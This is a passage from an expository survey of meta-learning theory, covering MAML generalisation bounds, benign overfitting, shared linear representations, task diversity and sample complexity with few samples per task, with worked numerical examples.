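Neural networks violate the central assumption, strong convexity. Swapping two hidden units along with their weights gives a different θ that computes the same function, so the loss can have several minima, whereas a strongly convex loss has only one. Fallah and colleagues note that convexity of the loss and the objective would be enough for similar bounds, but networks don't meet that condition either.

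Stability proofs for non-convex losses require outer steps that shrink like 1/t. The sizes of the first T steps then add up to only about ln T, while reaching a gradient of size ε can require a sum of order 1/ε². T may then have to be of order e^(1/ε²). For ε = 0.1 and constants of 1, that is about 10⁴³ steps, compared with 100 steps of constant size.

Al-Shedivat and colleagues give a bound for this case proportional to T√(ln(1/δ)/n). With T = 20,000 outer steps, as in Fallah and colleagues' small simulation, and constants of 1, the bound falls below 1 only with more than a billion tasks. Guan and colleagues sharpen the stability estimate for training runs with more steps than tasks, but their bounds also assume step-size conditions that practical training may not meet.

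Adding enough convexity to the adaptation rule partly solves this problem. Wang and Arora cover *weakly convex* losses, which become convex when a large enough multiple of the squared distance from a centre is added. The penalty that pulls W towards θ is such a term, but it must be strong, which leaves W little freedom to adapt.

Another approach analyses extremely wide networks, whose weights change so little in training that the network behaves almost like a linear model. *Global Convergence and Generalization Bound of Gradient-Based Meta-Learning with Deep Neural Nets* (2020) proves that gradient-based meta-learning with such networks reaches a global minimum of the training loss, and gives a generalisation bound. Convergence alone would not rule out overfitting, as Zhang, Holtz and colleagues (2025) note in *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels*.

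### Fitting the training data perfectly

Networks trained with MAML often have more parameters than training data points, about 6 million against 1 to 3 million in one set of image experiments from 2018. They can fit even the noise and may still do well on new tasks, which theorists call *benign overfitting*. Chen, Lu and Chen (2022), in *Understanding Benign Overfitting in Gradient-Based Meta Learning*, analyse it for linear predictors whose number of parameters d exceeds the total number of data points nm. Many values of θ then fit the data equally well, and they study the one with the smallest norm, which gradient descent tends towards.

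Their condition concerns the *strength* of each direction in the input space, meaning the variance of the inputs along it. One adaptation step multiplies an error in θ along a direction of strength s by 1 − αs, so after adaptation the direction counts with strength s(1 − αs)². For label noise of variance σ², the noise part of their bound on the excess meta-risk is, up to constants,

σ² (k/(nm) + nm/r)(1 + V).

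Here k is the number of strong directions, r is the effective number of weak ones, and V measures how much the input distributions differ between tasks. With 1,000 data points, 20 strong directions and 100,000 equally weak ones, the first bracket is 0.02 + 0.01. A perfect fit also fits the noise in the 1,000 labels, but this noise is spread across the weak directions, and a new input has little overlap with any of them.

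The combined strength of the weak directions must also be small, because another term in the bound is proportional to √(S/(nm)), where S is the sum of all the directions' strengths divided by the largest strength. If each weak direction has a ten-thousandth of the strength of a strong one, S is 30 and the square root is 0.17. If each has a hundredth, S is 1,020, the square root is about 1, and the bound no longer gives a guarantee.

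The condition is stricter for MAML than for ordinary training on the pooled data, since it applies to the strengths after adaptation, and the factor V grows with the differences between tasks. But if α is at most 1/(3s₁), where s₁ is the largest strength, data that satisfy the condition for ordinary training also satisfy it for MAML. The function s(1 − αs)² increases until s = 1/(3α), so with such an α the directions keep the same order of strength after adaptation.

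The bound allows less variation in the tasks' true parameters. Chen, Lu and Chen assume that these parameters vary by an amount proportional to 1/d in each direction, so adding parameters does not increase the total variation. Huang, Liang and Huang (2022), in *Provable Generalization of Overparameterized Meta-learning Trained with SGD*, drop this assumption and find a sharp limit. They train on each task once, so the number of outer steps equals n. A label from task i is the average task's prediction, plus ordinary noise, plus a deviation because task i's parameters differ from the average. That deviation acts as additional noise when learning the average task.

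Suppose the k-th direction has strength 1/(k lnᵖ(k+1)), with p > 1, and the true parameters vary along it with variance lnʳ(k+1). If d grows as a power of n, the extra noise can grow like (ln n)^(r−p+1), while the effect of each unit of noise shrinks like 1/(ln n)ᵖ, so the excess meta-risk vanishes if and only if r < 2p − 1. For identical tasks it always vanishes, but slowly. With p = 2, increasing the number of tasks from a thousand to a million makes the bound only four times smaller. If the strengths fall as 1/k², the excess meta-risk falls at a rate of about 1/√n for any r.

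Ju, Liang and Shroff (2023) conclude in *Theoretical Characterization of the Generalization Performance of Overfitted Meta-Learning* that benign overfitting is easier to observe when the noise and the differences between the tasks' true parameters are large. This need not contradict the other two papers, because benign overfitting can be easier to observe even when the error is not lower. Noise increases the error most when the number of parameters is close to the number of data points, so with more noise, adding parameters beyond that point reduces the error more.

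### The size and number of inner steps

In the model of Huang and colleagues, the best starting point is the average task whatever the step size, because all tasks have the same input distribution. The learner can therefore train with one inner step size and use another at test time. For inputs with a few strong directions of strength s₁ and many weak ones of strength s₀, their bound on the excess is, apart from a small remainder,

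A/(1 − αs₁)² + B(1 − αs₀)²,

where α is the training step and A and B depend on the data. With αs₁ = 0.5 the first term is 4A, and with αs₁ = −0.5 it is 0.44A. A positive step removes part of the error in θ along the strong directions before scoring, so the score contains less information about θ. A *negative* step, which moves away from the task's solution, magnifies the error and makes it easier to measure. Alberto Bernacchia had already found that negative training steps can be optimal in a simpler model.

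Huang and colleagues observe that the test error rises and then falls as α increases from negative to positive values, and they attribute this to the trade-off between the two terms in the formula. But both terms are convex in α over the permitted range, so their sum cannot rise and then fall.

The advice also depends on the tasks having the same curvature. For the losses ½W² and (W−1)², training with a step of −½ gives θ = 0.78. After a normal step of ½ at test time, the first task has a loss of 0.076. The same step gives a loss of zero from the best starting point and 0.056 from the starting point found by pre-training without adaptation.

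The number of gradient steps matters because each one reuses the task's sample. Al-Shedivat and colleagues analyse Reptile, a relative of MAML that they treat as evaluating the adapted model on the same data used to adapt it. The sample-level term in their bound is proportional to the number of inner steps divided by m. In Ding and colleagues' bound for convex losses, one term is proportional to the number of outer steps times the number of inner gradient steps. With proximal steps instead of gradient steps, the corresponding term shrinks exponentially.

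### Learning the settings instead of the starting point

Goyal, Rongali and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Guarantees on Data-Driven Tuning of Gradient Descent with Langevin Updates*, use θ for the settings of the inner algorithm. Each update is

W ← W − α(∇L(W) + r(W; θ)) + √(2α) ξ,

where L is the loss on the task's sample, r is the gradient of a penalty that θ determines, and ξ is fresh random noise. The learner fits both θ and α across tasks. Because of the noise, W does not settle at one point. It keeps moving, and in a long run with small steps it visits each region about as often as the posterior distribution prescribes. The learner then averages the predictions of the last few values of W.

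If the penalty matches the true distribution of tasks, this average gives the best prediction under squared loss. Plain gradient descent with the same penalty finds the most probable W, which is a worse choice when the posterior is skewed.

For a fixed accuracy, the number of tasks needed to learn h settings is of order dh ln d, where d is the number of parameters in W. With two settings and 1,000 parameters, that is about 14,000 tasks, up to constants. The factor d appears because the number of updates the algorithm needs is roughly proportional to d, and the loss can depend on the settings in more complicated ways after a longer run. A learner that only chose from a list of a thousand settings could use the bound for finite lists, which required 496 tasks for any d, but the list might not contain a good setting.

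The theorem requires a convex loss and a strongly convex penalty, so it too excludes deep networks. It also assumes that the learner finds the settings with the lowest loss on the training tasks, but Goyal and colleagues searched for them by gradient descent in their experiments. On synthetic linear regression tasks with a lopsided prior, the learned settings did as well as the theoretically optimal ones did with ten times as many updates. The theoretical settings are optimal only for long runs, while the learner can tune its settings to the short run it will use.

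## How many tasks it takes to learn a shared representation

Baxter suspected that his theorem for learned features required far more training tasks than necessary. Statisticians have since determined almost exactly how much data the problem takes when the features are linear.

In the standard model each input x is a list of d numbers, and the label in task i is

y = βᵢ · x + noise, where βᵢ = θWᵢ.

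θ is a table with d rows and k columns, the same for every task, and k is much smaller than d. It converts x into k features, and Wᵢ holds task i's weights for them. The task vectors βᵢ therefore all lie in one k-dimensional subspace, which is all the learner has to find, since a new task's head can undo any rotation of the features. Each task might be to predict the demand for one product from a thousand economic indicators that matter only through ten combinations.

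Suppose d = 1000 and k = 10, the noise has variance 1, the task vectors have length 1, and the inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The risk of always predicting zero then exceeds the oracle's risk by 1.

### Counting the unknowns

Let m₀ be the number of samples from the new task, while each training task has m. A learner that starts from scratch must estimate d numbers, and its excess risk is about d/m₀. It needs more than a thousand samples to do better than always predicting zero. If it knows θ, it must estimate only k numbers, and its excess risk is about k/m₀, or 0.1 with a hundred samples.

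Specifying a k-dimensional subspace takes k(d−k) numbers, here 9,900, or roughly dk. Each training task adds k weights of its own. Since every sample supplies one equation, the nm training samples can determine all the unknowns only if nm is at least about dk + nk, which means

m ≥ k + dk/n.

This is Baxter's condition on m, with k features and dk weights. The count requires only n ≥ k, because fewer than k vectors cannot span k dimensions. So n can be far smaller than dk.

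### Two upper bounds

Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan (2020), in *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations*, estimate the subspace by averaging y²xxᵀ over all tasks. This gives a matrix whose entry for coordinates a and b is the mean of y²xₐx_b. They don't average y·x because tasks with opposite weights would cancel. If a task uses only the first coordinate, so that y = x₁ + noise, then y²x₁² averages 4 and y²x₂² averages 2. The matrix is therefore larger in the directions that tasks use, and its top k eigenvectors estimate the subspace. When the tasks are spread evenly over ten directions, the gap for each direction falls from 2 to 0.2, so a subspace with more directions takes more data to estimate.

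Let δ be the sine of the largest angle between the learned subspace and the true one. It is 0 if they coincide and 1 if the learned subspace misses a direction completely. Fitting the new task's head on the learned features gives an excess risk of order δ² + k/m₀. For evenly spread tasks the total is, up to logarithms,

dk²/(nm) + k/m₀.

In *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2020) analysed the θ that minimises the training loss and removed a factor of k, reaching dk/(nm) + k/m₀. The two theorems have quite different conditions.

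| | Tripuraneni and colleagues | Du and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per training task | any number, if nm is at least of order dk² | well above d |
| Training tasks | enough to reach that total | at least 2k |
| Inputs | standard Gaussian | may differ between tasks, if training inputs vary wherever the new task's do |
| New task | any weights of bounded size | random weights that favour no direction |
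| Method | one eigenvector calculation | exact minimum of a non-convex loss |

Du and colleagues require m to be large enough for the learner to solve each training task alone, so their result suits a few large data sets followed by a small one. With 20 tasks of 50,000 samples each, the first term of their bound is 0.01, and with 100 samples from the new task, the second is 0.1. Baxter's theorem would require on the order of 10,000 tasks, one for each entry of θ. If the new task's weights are fixed instead of random, the bound of Du and colleagues grows by a factor of at most k.

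Although the loss is non-convex, gradient descent can plausibly find the true subspace. Tripuraneni and colleagues prove that, given enough samples and a penalty that balances the sizes of θ and the weights, every local minimum within a suitable region is close to that subspace.

Sharing can also hurt when δ² exceeds d/m₀. The error carried over from θ may then outweigh the benefit of sharing, and learning the new task from scratch would work better.

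*Bridging Lifelong and Multi-Task Representation Learning via Algorithm and Complexity Measure* (2025) studies the related problem of doing well on all n tasks when the learner meets them in sequence. Its bound on the total is (kn + dk³)/ε² samples for error ε, so the number of samples per task approaches k/ε² once n passes dk². The bound is not meant to be the sharpest possible, and parameter counting suggests that the number of samples per task levels off much earlier, at about n = d.

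### Why extra samples count here

Both bounds divide the term for learning θ by nm. The example with all-0 and all-1 tasks showed that this is impossible for environments in general. A general bound that Maurer and others proved in 2016 has a leading term of k√(d/n) when applied to this problem. With the example values of k and d, that term is 316/√n, which falls below 1 only after 100,000 tasks.

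The linear model assumes that a single θ is exactly right for every task, so the learner doesn't have to estimate an average over the environment. If θ is missing a direction that a task uses, the learner can detect the error from that task's data, and more easily with a large sample. The learner needs the n tasks to use all k directions between them.

### Task diversity

Suppose that every training task uses only the first direction, so each βᵢ is the first column of θ or its negative. The learner will find that column, but the data don't depend on the other nine, so its estimates of them are guesses that more such tasks would not improve. The training loss doesn't reveal the problem, because it is already as low as it can be. On a new task whose weights point in a random direction, the one correct feature accounts for a tenth of the signal on average, and the excess risk stays near 0.9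 however large m₀ is, unless the learner abandons θ. Tripuraneni and colleagues use a milder version in which the tasks cover all directions but one, and the column for that direction is still impossible to recover.

This failure matters less if new tasks come from the same environment as the training tasks. If none of 100 independent training tasks depends on some direction, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the tasks in 𝒯 do, and failing on those adds little to the average loss. The failure matters more when new tasks come from 𝒰, or when doing well on the rare tasks is important.

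The eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ … ≥ λₖ of the matrix WᵢWᵢᵀ, averaged over the training tasks, measure how diverse the tasks are. Each eigenvalue measures how strongly the tasks use one direction. The eigenvalues add up to 1, so λₖ ranges from 0, when the tasks miss a direction, to 1/k, when they use all k directions equally. Du and colleagues require λₖ to be at least some constant fraction of 1/k.

### Many small tasks or a few large ones

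For evenly spread tasks, Tripuraneni and colleagues proved that no method can bring δ² below the order of dk/(nm), a factor of k under what their own method achieves. Niu, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Shared Representations*, closed this gap. Up to logarithms, the best possible δ² is of order

(dk/(nm)) · (1 + k/m).

The first factor is the parameter count. The second is a penalty for small tasks, and it matters once m falls to about k, because a task with fewer than k samples cannot determine its own k weights. With a budget of one million samples and constants of 1:

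| Training tasks | Samples from each | δ² |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.010 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.011 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.020 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 0.060 |

Niu and colleagues' method can work with as few as two samples per task, far fewer than the d samples that Du and colleagues need. For a fixed sampling budget, Niu and colleagues recommend collecting more data from fewer clients, provided there are enough of them. They also find that, unless the training tasks are tiny, a new task gains from the shared features only if its own sample is smaller than about nm/k, here 100,000. The owner of a larger data set has no statistical reason to use the shared features, although the others would benefit from that data.

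### Rare directions

When some directions are rarer than others, the upper and lower bounds of Niu and colleagues for δ² still differed by a factor of λ₁/λₖ in one term. Cai, Chakraborty and Kpotufe (2026), in *The Geometry of Multitask Learning*, removed this factor in November 2026 for linear regression with well-conditioned inputs. The optimal order is

δ² ≈ d/(λₖnm) + d/(λₖ²nm²),

and never more than 1.

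To understand the two terms, suppose each task first produces its own rough estimate of βᵢ. With m samples, the noise in this estimate has variance about 1/m in every coordinate. The first term dominates when a direction's strength λₖ is above 1/m, so that it stands out from the noise, and the second dominates when λₖ is below 1/m. For even tasks λₖ = 1/k, so the change happens at m = k, as in the formula of Niu and colleagues.

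In an example from Cai and colleagues, n − 1 tasks share one direction and a single task has another, so λ₂ = 1/n. Take d = 1000, with 1,000 tasks of 10,000 samples each. The older upper bound on δ² is about dn/m = 100, which is vacuous. The new bound is about d/m = 0.1, the same as the rare task's data would give alone. With 100,000 tasks, the new bound's second term, dn/m², reaches 1. Noise in the other tasks' estimates then hides the rare task, and adding more common tasks makes the full subspace harder to find.

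The average error is much smaller than δ² suggests. A new task from the same mix needs the rare direction with probability 1/n, so an error of d/m on such a task contributes d/(nm) to the meta-risk. The error from estimating the common direction from the pooled data is of the same order. Rare directions mainly weaken the guarantee for individual tasks and for environments where those directions are no longer rare.

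If the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the noise in the least-squares estimates is also uneven across directions, and this can tilt the estimated subspace by an amount that does not shrink as n grows. Cai and colleagues reach the optimum by rescaling the estimates so that the average noise is equal in all directions. The least-squares step needs at least d samples per task, and the theory treats k as known.

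### Variation outside the shared subspace

Practitioners often want training tasks to be as diverse as possible, but diversity helps only if the features can express it. Datta, Hengartner and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Insight into Meta-Learning via Predictor Subspace Characterization*, let each task vector have a part outside the shared subspace, with variance φ in each of the d − k remaining directions. They call φ the task diversity, so in their terminology more diversity is harmful. What matters is the share of the total variance that lies inside the subspace,

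k / (k + φ(d−k)).

The simulations used 100 training tasks of 50 samples each, with d = 100 and k = 10. At φ = 0.01, the 10 shared directions hold 92% of the variance, and predictions explained 92% of the variance of the labels on new tasks. At φ = 0.20, the 90 outside directions hold 65% of the variance. The learned subspace then often had at least one direction at a right angle to the true subspace, and predictions explained only 65% of the variance of the labels.

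To check that the total amount of variation was not responsible, a further experiment held it fixed and changed φ and k together. Predictions were similar when the subspace held 85% or 42% of the variance and much worse at 17%. Because k also fell from 10 to 2, the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of that share. The theorems still suggest choosing tasks that are spread evenly within the subspace future tasks will use and that lie close to it.

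Experiments with real data also support this. *Meta-learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification* (2026) compared uniform sampling of training tasks with sampling equally often from each group of similar tasks. Performance was more closely related to the similarity between training and test tasks than to task diversity.

### What a training sample is worth

The term k/m₀ does not depend on nm, because even a learner that knows θ exactly must estimate the new task's k weights. With a million training samples and a hundred from the new task, k/m₀ is about 0.1 and the other term is about 0.01. One more sample from the new task then lowers the risk about as much as 100,000 more training samples would. The two terms are equal at nm = d·m₀, and beyond that point more training data can at most halve the risk.

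Training samples are worth far less if the tasks have no subspace in common. Lucas, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical bounds on estimation error for meta-learning*, consider J possible tasks whose parameters are some minimum distance apart, so that estimating well amounts to identifying the right one. Let c be the loss from missing by half that distance, and let the KL divergence between any two tasks be at most α bits per sample. Whatever the method, its worst-case risk is at least

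c · [1 − (1 + α(m₀ + nm/(J−1))) / log₂ J].

In this bound, a sample from a training task counts as only 1/(J−1) of a sample from the new task. For linear regression in d dimensions, J grows like 2ᵈ, so in ten dimensions about a thousand training samples count as one sample from the new task.

If the learner sees only some of the J tasks, even unlimited data from those tasks cannot bring the risk to zero. For example, with J = 1024, α = 0.1 and m₀ = 20, the lower bound on the risk is 0.7c without any training tasks. If the learner knows 512 of the tasks perfectly, the bound is still 0.6c, because the new task is one of the other 512 and the training data only rule out the tasks already seen.

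Lucas and colleagues also give an upper bound for tasks scattered around a common centre. With unlimited samples from every training task, the training data are worth at most a constant times σ²/s² extra samples from the new task, where σ² is the noise variance and s² the variance between tasks. In the Gaussian example this ratio was 4, which is why the best rule for four samples gave the centre and the sample mean equal weight. As training data accumulate, the upper bound therefore levels off above zero, but their lower bound for linear regression falls to zero. They attribute the gap to their proof of the lower bound.

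### Non-linear features

Du and colleagues extend their theorem to any family of feature maps. When all tasks have the same input distribution and the earlier diversity conditions hold, a complexity measure C of the family replaces dk, and the bound becomes C/(nm) + k/m₀. A number of tasks proportional to k can again be enough, provided each task has enough samples to compare all the feature maps in the family.

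The same paper also covers networks with one hidden layer, with labels generated by another network of the same form. The learner keeps the hidden layer and retrains only the output weights. The excess risk is then of order R(√(S/(nm)) + √(s/m₀)), where R measures the size of the weights, S is the total variance of the features and s is their variance in the strongest direction. Training from scratch would give R√(S/m₀), so the gain is large if the variance is spread over many directions. The result assumes that training finds the global minimum, which known methods guarantee only for networks that may need to be exponentially wide.

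Cai and colleagues proved the first lower bounds for non-linear problems. They study standard Gaussian inputs x and labels that depend on βᵢ · x through a fixed function. For binary labels, their upper and lower bounds match up to constants and have the same two terms as in the linear case. For numerical labels with added noise, a logarithmic gap remains between the bounds. Neither result covers features that are non-linear functions of x.

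### Learning less than a subspace

In some problems, the tasks share less than a full subspace. In sparse regression, only k of the d coordinates matter, and θ is the list of those coordinates. There are about dᵏ such lists, so identifying one takes on the order of k ln d samples, here about 69, compared with 10,000 for a subspace. *The Sample Complexity of Meta Sparse Regression* (Wang and Honorio, 2020) finds the list by pooling all the data and fitting one regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. It gives an upper bound of order k ln d / m tasks and a matching lower bound, so m can stay constant as k and d grow.

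Pooling works under the assumption that the tasks' weights scatter around a common average vector that is nonzero in all k relevant coordinates. If the weights averaged to zero, the pooled regression would have no signal to detect. The theorem guarantees only that the method selects no irrelevant coordinates. Selecting every relevant one requires a small penalty, but the theorem's penalty contains the spread between tasks times √(k⁵m³ ln d/n). Unless the tasks are nearly identical, making this penalty small takes many more tasks than k ln d / m. A much smaller penalty was enough in the simulations.

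The shared parameter can also be just the strength of a penalty. For a combination of two common penalties, earlier work proved that d/ε² tasks are enough to choose strengths within ε of the best, and that the dependence on d is unavoidable in the worst case. *Distribution-dependent Generalization Bounds for Tuning Linear Regression Across Tasks* (Balcan, Goyal and Sharma, 2025) shows that this dependence disappears for well-behaved data, such as independent samples with light tails and m somewhat larger than d. With d = 1000 and ε = 0.1, about 100,000 tasks are needed in the worst case and a few hundred in the favourable case, up to constants and logarithms.

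### When more training data improves the rate

In the bounds for shared features, more training data shrinks the first term, but the error from the new task still falls as k/m₀. Practitioners, however, observe that larger pre-training sets make adaptation more efficient. *Provable Data Scaling Law for Meta Learning via Complexity Minimization* proposes an explanation in which the learner chooses the features that allow the simplest heads. It estimates how complex a head each training task needs with given features, then picks the features that minimize the largest estimate. Larger samples make these estimates more accurate.

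The paper proves that the excess risk on a new task is at most of order

(m₀/ln m₀)^(−β* + e), where e is of order 1/(ln m)^γ.

Here β* is the best exponent that any features in the family achieve on all tasks, and γ is between 0 and 1. As m grows, the exponent slowly approaches β*. With β* = 0.8, γ = 1, m₀ = 1000 and constants of 1, raising m from a thousand to a million lowers the bound from 0.038 to 0.027, and its limit is 0.019. The number of tasks has to grow only like a power of ln m, provided that random tasks come close to every kind of task in the environment.

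The theorem requires the family of feature maps to satisfy two conditions on its size at once. The paper leaves open how to construct such a family, so the result does not yet apply to any known network. In practice, though, adding a penalty on the size of the head to standard meta-learning methods consistently reduced the number of samples that new tasks needed.

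## The fewest samples per task that suffice

The bounds for shared linear features in regression require assumptions about the inputs, such as that they are Gaussian. In *Metalearning with Very Few Samples Per Task*, Aliakbarpour, Bairaktari and colleagues (2024) drop all such assumptions and ask how small m, the number of samples per task, can be when the number of tasks is unlimited.

Their tasks have yes-or-no labels. θ is again a table that converts d input numbers into k features, and W is a *halfspace*, which consists of a weight for each feature and a cut-off. The label is 1 if the weighted sum of the features reaches the cut-off, and 0 otherwise. With two features, W is a line that divides the plane into a 1 side and a 0 side. For example, each task could be sorting one person's email into important and unimportant, with features that everyone shares and personal weights.

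The guarantees are *distribution-free*, meaning they hold for every environment. Some also require the environment to be *realisable*, which means that for some θ, each task has a halfspace that classifies it without error. As in Baxter's model, the risk of θ on a task is the error of the best halfspace.

### Solving all the training tasks

A class of classifiers *shatters* a set of points if it can produce every possible labelling of them. The *VC dimension* of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters. Lines in the plane shatter three points that form a triangle but no set of four, so their VC dimension is 3. Halfspaces in d dimensions have VC dimension d + 1. Without assumptions on the distribution, learning to within ε of the best error in the class takes on the order of (VC dimension)/ε² samples.

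Aliakbarpour and colleagues extend this rule to multi-task learning, where the learner must return a good classifier for each of the n training tasks. They treat the n classifiers as a single function that takes a task number and an input and returns a label. The VC dimension of the class of such functions determines the total number of samples nm. It is

- n(d + 1) if n ≤ k,
- of order dk + kn if n > k.

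Up to k tasks, sharing brings no gain, because θ can reserve one feature for each task. That feature can be any weighted sum of the d inputs, so the tasks do not restrict each other. Beyond k tasks they must reuse features, and each task needs about

(dk/n + k)/ε²

samples. The proof of the upper bound writes each label as the sign of a polynomial in the entries of θ and the n halfspaces, then uses a 1968 theorem of Warren that limits how many sign patterns such polynomials can produce.

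With d = 1000 and k = 5, each task needs about 1,000/ε² samples if there are at most five tasks, about 105/ε² if there are 50, and about 10/ε² if there are 1,000. With 1,000 tasks, about half of each task's samples go toward learning θ and half toward learning the task's own halfspace. These figures leave out constants, and the explicit bounds in the proof only place the VC dimension per task between 6 and 88 for 1,000 tasks.

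A multi-task learner needs at least on the order of k/ε samples from each task, however many tasks there are, because it must return a good W for each. A meta-learner only has to return θ, and it needs far fewer samples per task.

### Why k + 1 samples are not enough

In the realisable case, k + 2 samples per task are enough to learn θ to any accuracy, given enough tasks, but k + 1 are not enough in general. So m can stay fixed while ε shrinks, whereas *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn* (2020) requires both n and m to be large enough for the desired accuracy.

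Halfspaces in k dimensions shatter any k + 1 points in general position, such as three points in the plane that are not on a line. With k + 1 samples per task, practically every θ therefore allows a perfect fit, so the training loss does not distinguish good θ from bad.

Could a cleverer method extract something else from such samples? Not for every environment, as a small case shows. Let k = 1 and d = 2, and take three points A, B and C that form a triangle. θ projects them onto a line, and the choice of θ decides which one lands in the middle. A task that labels B 0 and the others 1 has no error-free cut-off if B is in the middle, and has one if A or C is. Now compare two collections of tasks that all use these labels:

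- In three quarters of the tasks, all three points are equally likely. Each of the other tasks produces a single point, chosen at random.
- Each task produces just two of the points, equally often, and all three pairs are equally common.

In both collections, two samples from a random task give each ordered pair of different points with probability 1/12, and each point twice with probability 1/6. The data have the same distribution, but only the first collection rules out placing B in the middle. Repeating the construction with A and with C as the odd one out, and mixing the collections, gives three environments that have the same data distribution but require different points in the middle, so no learner can be right in all three, even with unlimited tasks.

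The impossibility result depends on allowing such environments. With Gaussian inputs, the regression methods described earlier recover the features from one or two samples per task.

### Certificates

Kirchberger proved in 1903 that if no halfspace in k dimensions fits a finite set of labelled points, then the set contains k + 2 points that no halfspace fits. On a line, these three points are a 0 between two 1s, or a 1 between two 0s. In the plane, four points are enough, such as the corners of a square whose opposite corners have the same label.

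Aliakbarpour and colleagues call an unfittable subset of this kind a *non-realisability certificate*. The certificate number of a class is the smallest c such that every labelled set the class cannot fit contains an unfittable subset of at most c points. The 2024 version of the paper uses the name "dual Helly number". The certificate number of halfspaces is k + 2, one more than their VC dimension. For other classes, either number can be much larger than the other.

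The certificate number is the smallest sample size that can reveal a bad θ. For each candidate θ, the learner computes the features of each training sample and checks whether any halfspace fits them. It then chooses the θ for which the fewest samples fail this check. In the realisable case, some θ has no failures.

### Two samples per task

The simplest example has one feature, an importance score that θ computes for each email as a weighted sum of its d properties. High scores always mean 1, and people differ only in their cut-off. The certificate number is then 2, because some cut-off fits the labels unless an email labelled 1 scores lower than one labelled 0.

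Suppose each person labels two emails. If the labels agree, the pair gives no information about θ. If they differ, θ must score the important email x above the other email x′, so θ·(x − x′) > 0. Each such pair is one labelled example for learning a halfspace through the origin in d dimensions, and the class of these halfspaces has VC dimension d. With enough people, we can therefore learn a θ that correctly orders nearly all such pairs from new people.

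The remaining step is to show that a θ that orders pairs well also allows a good cut-off. Aliakbarpour and colleagues prove that if the best cut-off for a task has error e, then a random pair from that task is in the wrong order with probability at least e². This probability can be much smaller than e. For example, a person's emails, ranked by score, might be unimportant in the lowest 40%, important in the next 10%, unimportant in the next 10% and important in the top 40%. The best cut-off then has an error of 10%, but a pair is in the wrong order only if it has one email from each of the two middle groups, which happens 2% of the time.

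To guarantee an average error of ε, the learner must therefore reduce the rate of misordered pairs to ε², which takes on the order of d ln(1/ε)/ε² tasks. For d = 1000 and ε = 0.1, with constants of 1, that is about 230,000 people with two emails each. Two emails are far too few to find a person's cut-off, but the learner can find θ without knowing the cut-offs.

### From pairs to k + 2 points

The general proof has the same two parts. The first treats each task's sample as one data point, following Maurer's parallel between the two levels. Each θ defines a yes-or-no function of a whole sample, and θ passes on a sample if some halfspace can fit it. The class of these functions has a VC dimension of order dk² when samples have k + 2 points. When n is large enough compared with dk², a θ that passes on all the training samples also passes on nearly all samples from new tasks.

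The second part must show that a θ with a high error on a task fails the test often enough. If N is large enough, a sample of N points is almost always unfittable. By Kirchberger's theorem, an unfittable sample contains at least one certificate, so k + 2 of its points picked at random form a certificate with probability at least 1/C(N, k + 2). For N = 100, this bound is 1 in 161,700 when k = 1 and about 1 in 16 billion when k = 5.

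Since N grows roughly like k/ε, the number of tasks in the final theorem is

n of order dk² · (C ln(1/ε)/ε)^(k+2),

where C is a constant. With d = 1000, k = 5, ε = 0.1 and C = 1, that is about 9 × 10¹³ tasks.

The argument counts only one certificate per large sample, while many samples contain a great number. But some tasks do fail this rarely. One example for k = 5 is a task on seven points that form a certificate only when all seven are present. One point has probability 0.94 and the other six have probability 0.01 each. The best halfspace misclassifies one of the other six, so its error is 1%. A sample of seven is unfittable only if all seven points appear, which has probability 7! × 0.94 × 0.01⁶, or about one in 200 million. A learner that only checks whether samples can be fitted would need hundreds of millions of such tasks to notice the error. The theorem doesn't settle whether another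 method could need fewer tasks.

θ also has to be adapted. A new task still needs on the order of k/ε² samples to find a good halfspace, or about 500 in this example, compared with seven from each training task. The usual assumption that training tasks and new tasks have equally many samples would hide the result.

Aliakbarpour and colleagues connect their theorem to the practice of adding small data sources from many subpopulations to the training sets of large models. Developers usually do this to improve accuracy for those groups, but a few examples from each of many groups can also improve the shared features for everyone. The theorem supports this in principle, but with task numbers like those above, we can conclude little from it about any real training set.

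### More samples per task

The exponential disappears when each task supplies enough samples to judge θ on that task alone. For d = 1000, k = 5 and ε = 0.1, with all constants set to 1, the results compare as follows:

| Method | Environment | Samples per task | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether samples fit | realisable | k + 2 = 7 | 9 × 10¹³ |
| Check whether larger samples fit | realisable | k ln(1/ε)/ε ≈ 115 | 13 million |
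| Compare the lowest error on each sample | any | (k + ln(1/ε))/ε² ≈ 730 | 840 million |
| Keep all the data and retrain for each new task | any | k ln(1/ε)/ε² ≈ 1,150 | 1,000 |

In the second and third rows, the number of tasks is polynomial: of order dk²/ε² and dk²/ε⁴, up to logarithms.

The last method needs only on the order of d tasks. It stores the training data, and when a new task arrives with its own m samples, it runs multi-task learning on all n + 1 tasks and returns the classifier for the new one. The new task comes from the same environment as the others, so its expected error equals the average over all n + 1 tasks, which the multi-task theorem bounds. This learner's "θ" is its whole training set, and each new task requires a full training run. The paper leaves open whether a learner that returns an ordinary feature map can match these numbers of tasks and samples.

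Conversely, any meta-learner can be converted to solve a fixed list of n tasks if each task has about ln n times as many samples as the meta-learner uses, plus the samples needed for adaptation. Meta-learning and solving a fixed list of tasks are therefore about equally hard when samples are plentiful. The conversions do not help at k + 2 samples per task, where only meta-learning is possible.

### When no representation fits perfectly

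Checking whether small samples fit is no longer reliable if even the best θ makes errors. The email example shows why. Suppose half of a person's emails are important, and compare two ways of scoring them, listed from the lowest score to the highest:

| θ | Ranking | Best error | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 10% important, 50% unimportant, 40% important | 10% | 10% |
| second | 30% unimportant, 20% important, 20% unimportant, 30% important | 20% | 8% |

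A learner that counts misordered pairs would choose the second θ, which has twice the error, and adding tasks would only make that choice more likely.

For such environments, Aliakbarpour and colleagues replace the yes-or-no test with the lowest error that any halfspace achieves on the sample, which is Baxter's empirical meta-risk. This error is unreliable with only k + 2 points, so the guarantee requires on the order of k/ε² samples per task (third row of the table of methods). The paper does not show that this many are necessary.

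### Which problems allow a fixed sample size

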